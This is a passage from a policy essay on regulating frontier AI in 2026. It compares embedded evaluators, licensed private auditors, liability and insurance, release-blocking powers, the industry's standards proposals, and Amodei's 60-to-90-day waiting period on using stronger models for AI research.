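Congress can also set deadlines for reviewing rules, or dates on which laws expire. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue it. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, but it can also end a useful law by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress was deadlocked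 over government funding. Review deadlines seem safer for frontier AI, because the old rule stays in force if the agency misses one.

Skladany proposes that some rules tighten automatically on "sliding scales", with stricter duties for more powerful models. He considers AI companies' own promises of this kind inadequate because they don't bind every company, carry no penalty and let each company decide what is sufficient. A statute could fix all three problems, and companies would know years ahead what the law would require. But somebody would still have to decide when a model had become powerful enough for a stricter duty, and OpenAI's pledge about "Critical" models was weakest on this point.

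Soft law is faster still. Marchant's article for Carnegie Council cites self-driving cars, for which more than a dozen governments have issued guidelines. He thinks companies have a reason to follow such guidelines, which is to avoid formal rules that could cost them more. He adds that soft law can become binding in practice, because courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles its industry has accepted, and insurers may refuse to cover it. All of this depends on binding law or the threat of it, since a company that expects Congress to do nothing has much less reason to follow a guideline.

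### Finding out what happens inside a company

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

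Anthropic committed to this immediately and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. None of the three state laws clearly requires a company to report such a speedup.

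Banking also shows how the arrangement can fail. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The press published excerpts in 2014, and the New York Fed rejected her allegations. Evaluators who share an office with the people they examine may come to depend on their goodwill or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators and barring them from working for the company for some years afterwards would help.

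The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company can also withdraw voluntary access. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to provide such access, which would prevent companies from withdrawing it and give evaluators more leverage when companies withhold it.

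Evaluators can't see everything, so incident reports still matter. But a company that searches hard for its own failures may hand evidence to a prosecutor, as OpenAI did with its 80 incidents. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA. An AI law could likewise waive the fine for an incident that a company found and promptly reported, but not for one that somebody else discovered first. The waiver should not cover lawsuits by victims, or a company could avoid paying for serious harm just by reporting it.

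Regulators can also get information from employees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same formula would give employees little incentive to report violations of the state AI laws. California's maximum penalty for one violation is too low to qualify. New York's maximum is $3 million, so the largest award would be $900,000, which may be less than a senior researcher would lose in shares by leaving.

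Legal protection may therefore matter more than rewards. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no rule. This is useful because much of what worries safety researchers is legal. But the law covers only employees whose job is to handle such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has less protection.

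### Private auditors with public licences

Governments that can't hire enough experts could license private regulators to oversee AI companies. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for such a system, which they called "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete for customers and lose their licences if they failed to achieve those outcomes.

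Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that joined would have to satisfy a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because companies are more stable. Developers update models almost weekly, and some thresholds written before 2024 missed the first "reasoning" models.

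Companies may shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose a company has inadequate safeguards and each auditor has a 20% chance of passing them by mistake. If the company can consult three auditors and use the best result, its chance of passing rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

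An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are hired and supervised could make rules harder to avoid. Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

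Governments could copy this by letting auditors compete for licences but choosing which auditor inspects each company. That would give up much of the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want, but it would still be worth doing because frontier AI auditors would have so few clients. An auditor with three clients would lose a third of its business if one left, so it would find it hard to fail any of them.

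### Liability, insurance and the power to block a release

Under liability law, no agency has to predict the next danger, because a court decides after harm occurs whether the developer took reasonable care. Ball would reduce developers' liability in exchange for oversight. Amodei disagrees, and thezvi quotes him as writing in November that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Ball's exchange makes sense if certification is strict, but if it is lax, victims lose both good oversight and the right to sue.

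Neither plan deals well with the worst harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company with $50 billion in assets can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It will therefore spend too little on prevention, even if courts work perfectly.

Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap and give insurers a reason to inspect their clients. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, and operators now share a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion per accident. But the act caps what they owe, which leaves the public exposed to any losses above the cap. AI would be harder to insure because insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe.

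A government that can block a release doesn't have to rely on money. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to let qualified outsiders test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough.

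The FAA used this kind of power when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. But it had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees. To block the right releases, a regulator needs reliable information about the products it reviews.

Critics also worry about who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Officials can already act abruptly without a new law. In 2026 the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

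Amodei addresses the danger, although Le Pogam implies that he ignores it. His June plan limits the power to the four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism, and his November plan requires a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still prefers such a process to letting companies weigh the risks to everybody else. The FRONTIER Act includes quick court hearings and orders that expire, which would make the power harder to abuse.

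### What the companies asked for in 2026

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI standards body. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers pay for and the SEC oversees. AI companies would fund it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

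Sam Altman supported Hassabis's plan and had argued in the Financial Times for an American-led international forum. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three leaders wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed mainly about how much power the government should have.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, also asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026).

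Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, which would close much of the gap in the regulation of unreleased models. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

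OpenAI published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI should surpass people. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests.

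| Plan | Who would test models | Who could stop one | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | An agency or licensed private bodies | The government, at release | Yes |
| Hassabis, July | A standards body that the companies fund | The standards body, once passing is compulsory | Not at first |
| Amodei, November | Agencies or licensed private bodies, plus embedded evaluators | The government, including during training and internal use | Yes |
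| OpenAI, November | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The gaps in the last row are serious. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI names no verifier or penalty and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its private code.

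According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would also use capability thresholds but have a qualified agency set them. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power would be easier to measure than a model's abilities, although companies can get more out of the same amount as their methods improve.

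### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to develop future frontier models. An agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers would keep using the previous model. If models' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) doubles every four months, a 60-day wait would leave researchers with a model whose time horizon is about 30% shorter than that of the best available model. With a 90-day wait, it would be about 40% shorter.

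Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar estimate for superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent support. Both estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

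These estimates are very uncertain and may be too high. Lifland assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by improving its research model in steps too small to count. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, since making a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to catch both tactics.

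A short wait is still worthwhile if people use it to study the new model before it shapes the next one. But it wouldn't give safety research as much time as Lifland thinks it needs. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China.

### Would these rules protect the companies that want them?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. The economic argument is that compliance has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up making $100 million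 in sales.

The usual reply to Sacks's objection is to exempt small companies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities, Amodei would cover only frontier companies, and the state laws already spare smaller developers their heaviest duties. This answers most of the objection, since few start-ups train models near the frontier. It doesn't help a challenger that would face the full cost of compliance as soon as it crossed the threshold. Duties that grow with a company's size would be fairer and would give companies less reason to stay just below the threshold.

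Le Pogam objects to rules aimed only at frontier companies because he thinks those companies will write the rules and "close the club" behind them. His warning fits the industry's planned Standards Authority better than it fits Amodei's proposals. Companies that design the test can design one they already pass. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", and a prestigious certificate can help a company win customers from rivals without one. An independent board reduces this risk if the companies don't choose its members.

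A second reply to Sacks is that the proposers have accepted limits on themselves first. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But it adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, not the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company acting alone could lose customers during a longer wait, but Anthropic has still not tried the wait it wants Congress to impose. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

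### Telling a sincere request from a self-serving one

A company that wants regulation should support particular bills, accept penalties that could hurt it, and lobby in private for what it advocates in public. Anthropic does well on the first of these, having supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter ones, a position most of the industry opposes.

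In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to let officials penalise developers before a disaster, but Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model before it causes any harm. He says the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules but are now plain. His explanation is reasonable, and the next Congress can test it by seeing whether Anthropic's lobbyists defend the power to block models when a bill includes it.

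The timing of Anthropic's appeals has attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called for a slowdown in June. Amodei published his November essay 11 days after the shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, though other news may have moved the price. We can't infer from the timing whether Amodei believes what he wrote.

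OpenAI does worse on the third test. Brockman signed an essay calling for limits on AI, but he also helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor. The money was his own, and he could oppose state laws because he wants national standards instead. But to be consistent, he should then support candidates who would write strong national standards, and Leading the Future campaigns for light ones. In OpenAI's favour, it paused training its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

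Refusing to support a ban is weaker evidence of bad faith. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects stopping because he fears that authoritarian states would develop the technology first and believes that companies can build AI safely. An executive would oppose the bill whether he sincerely held those views or only wanted to protect a very valuable company.

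How a company treats a rule after it passes may reveal more than how it campaigned. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework. A company can be fined only for breaking the commitments in the document written for the law, though there may be good legal reasons for having two.
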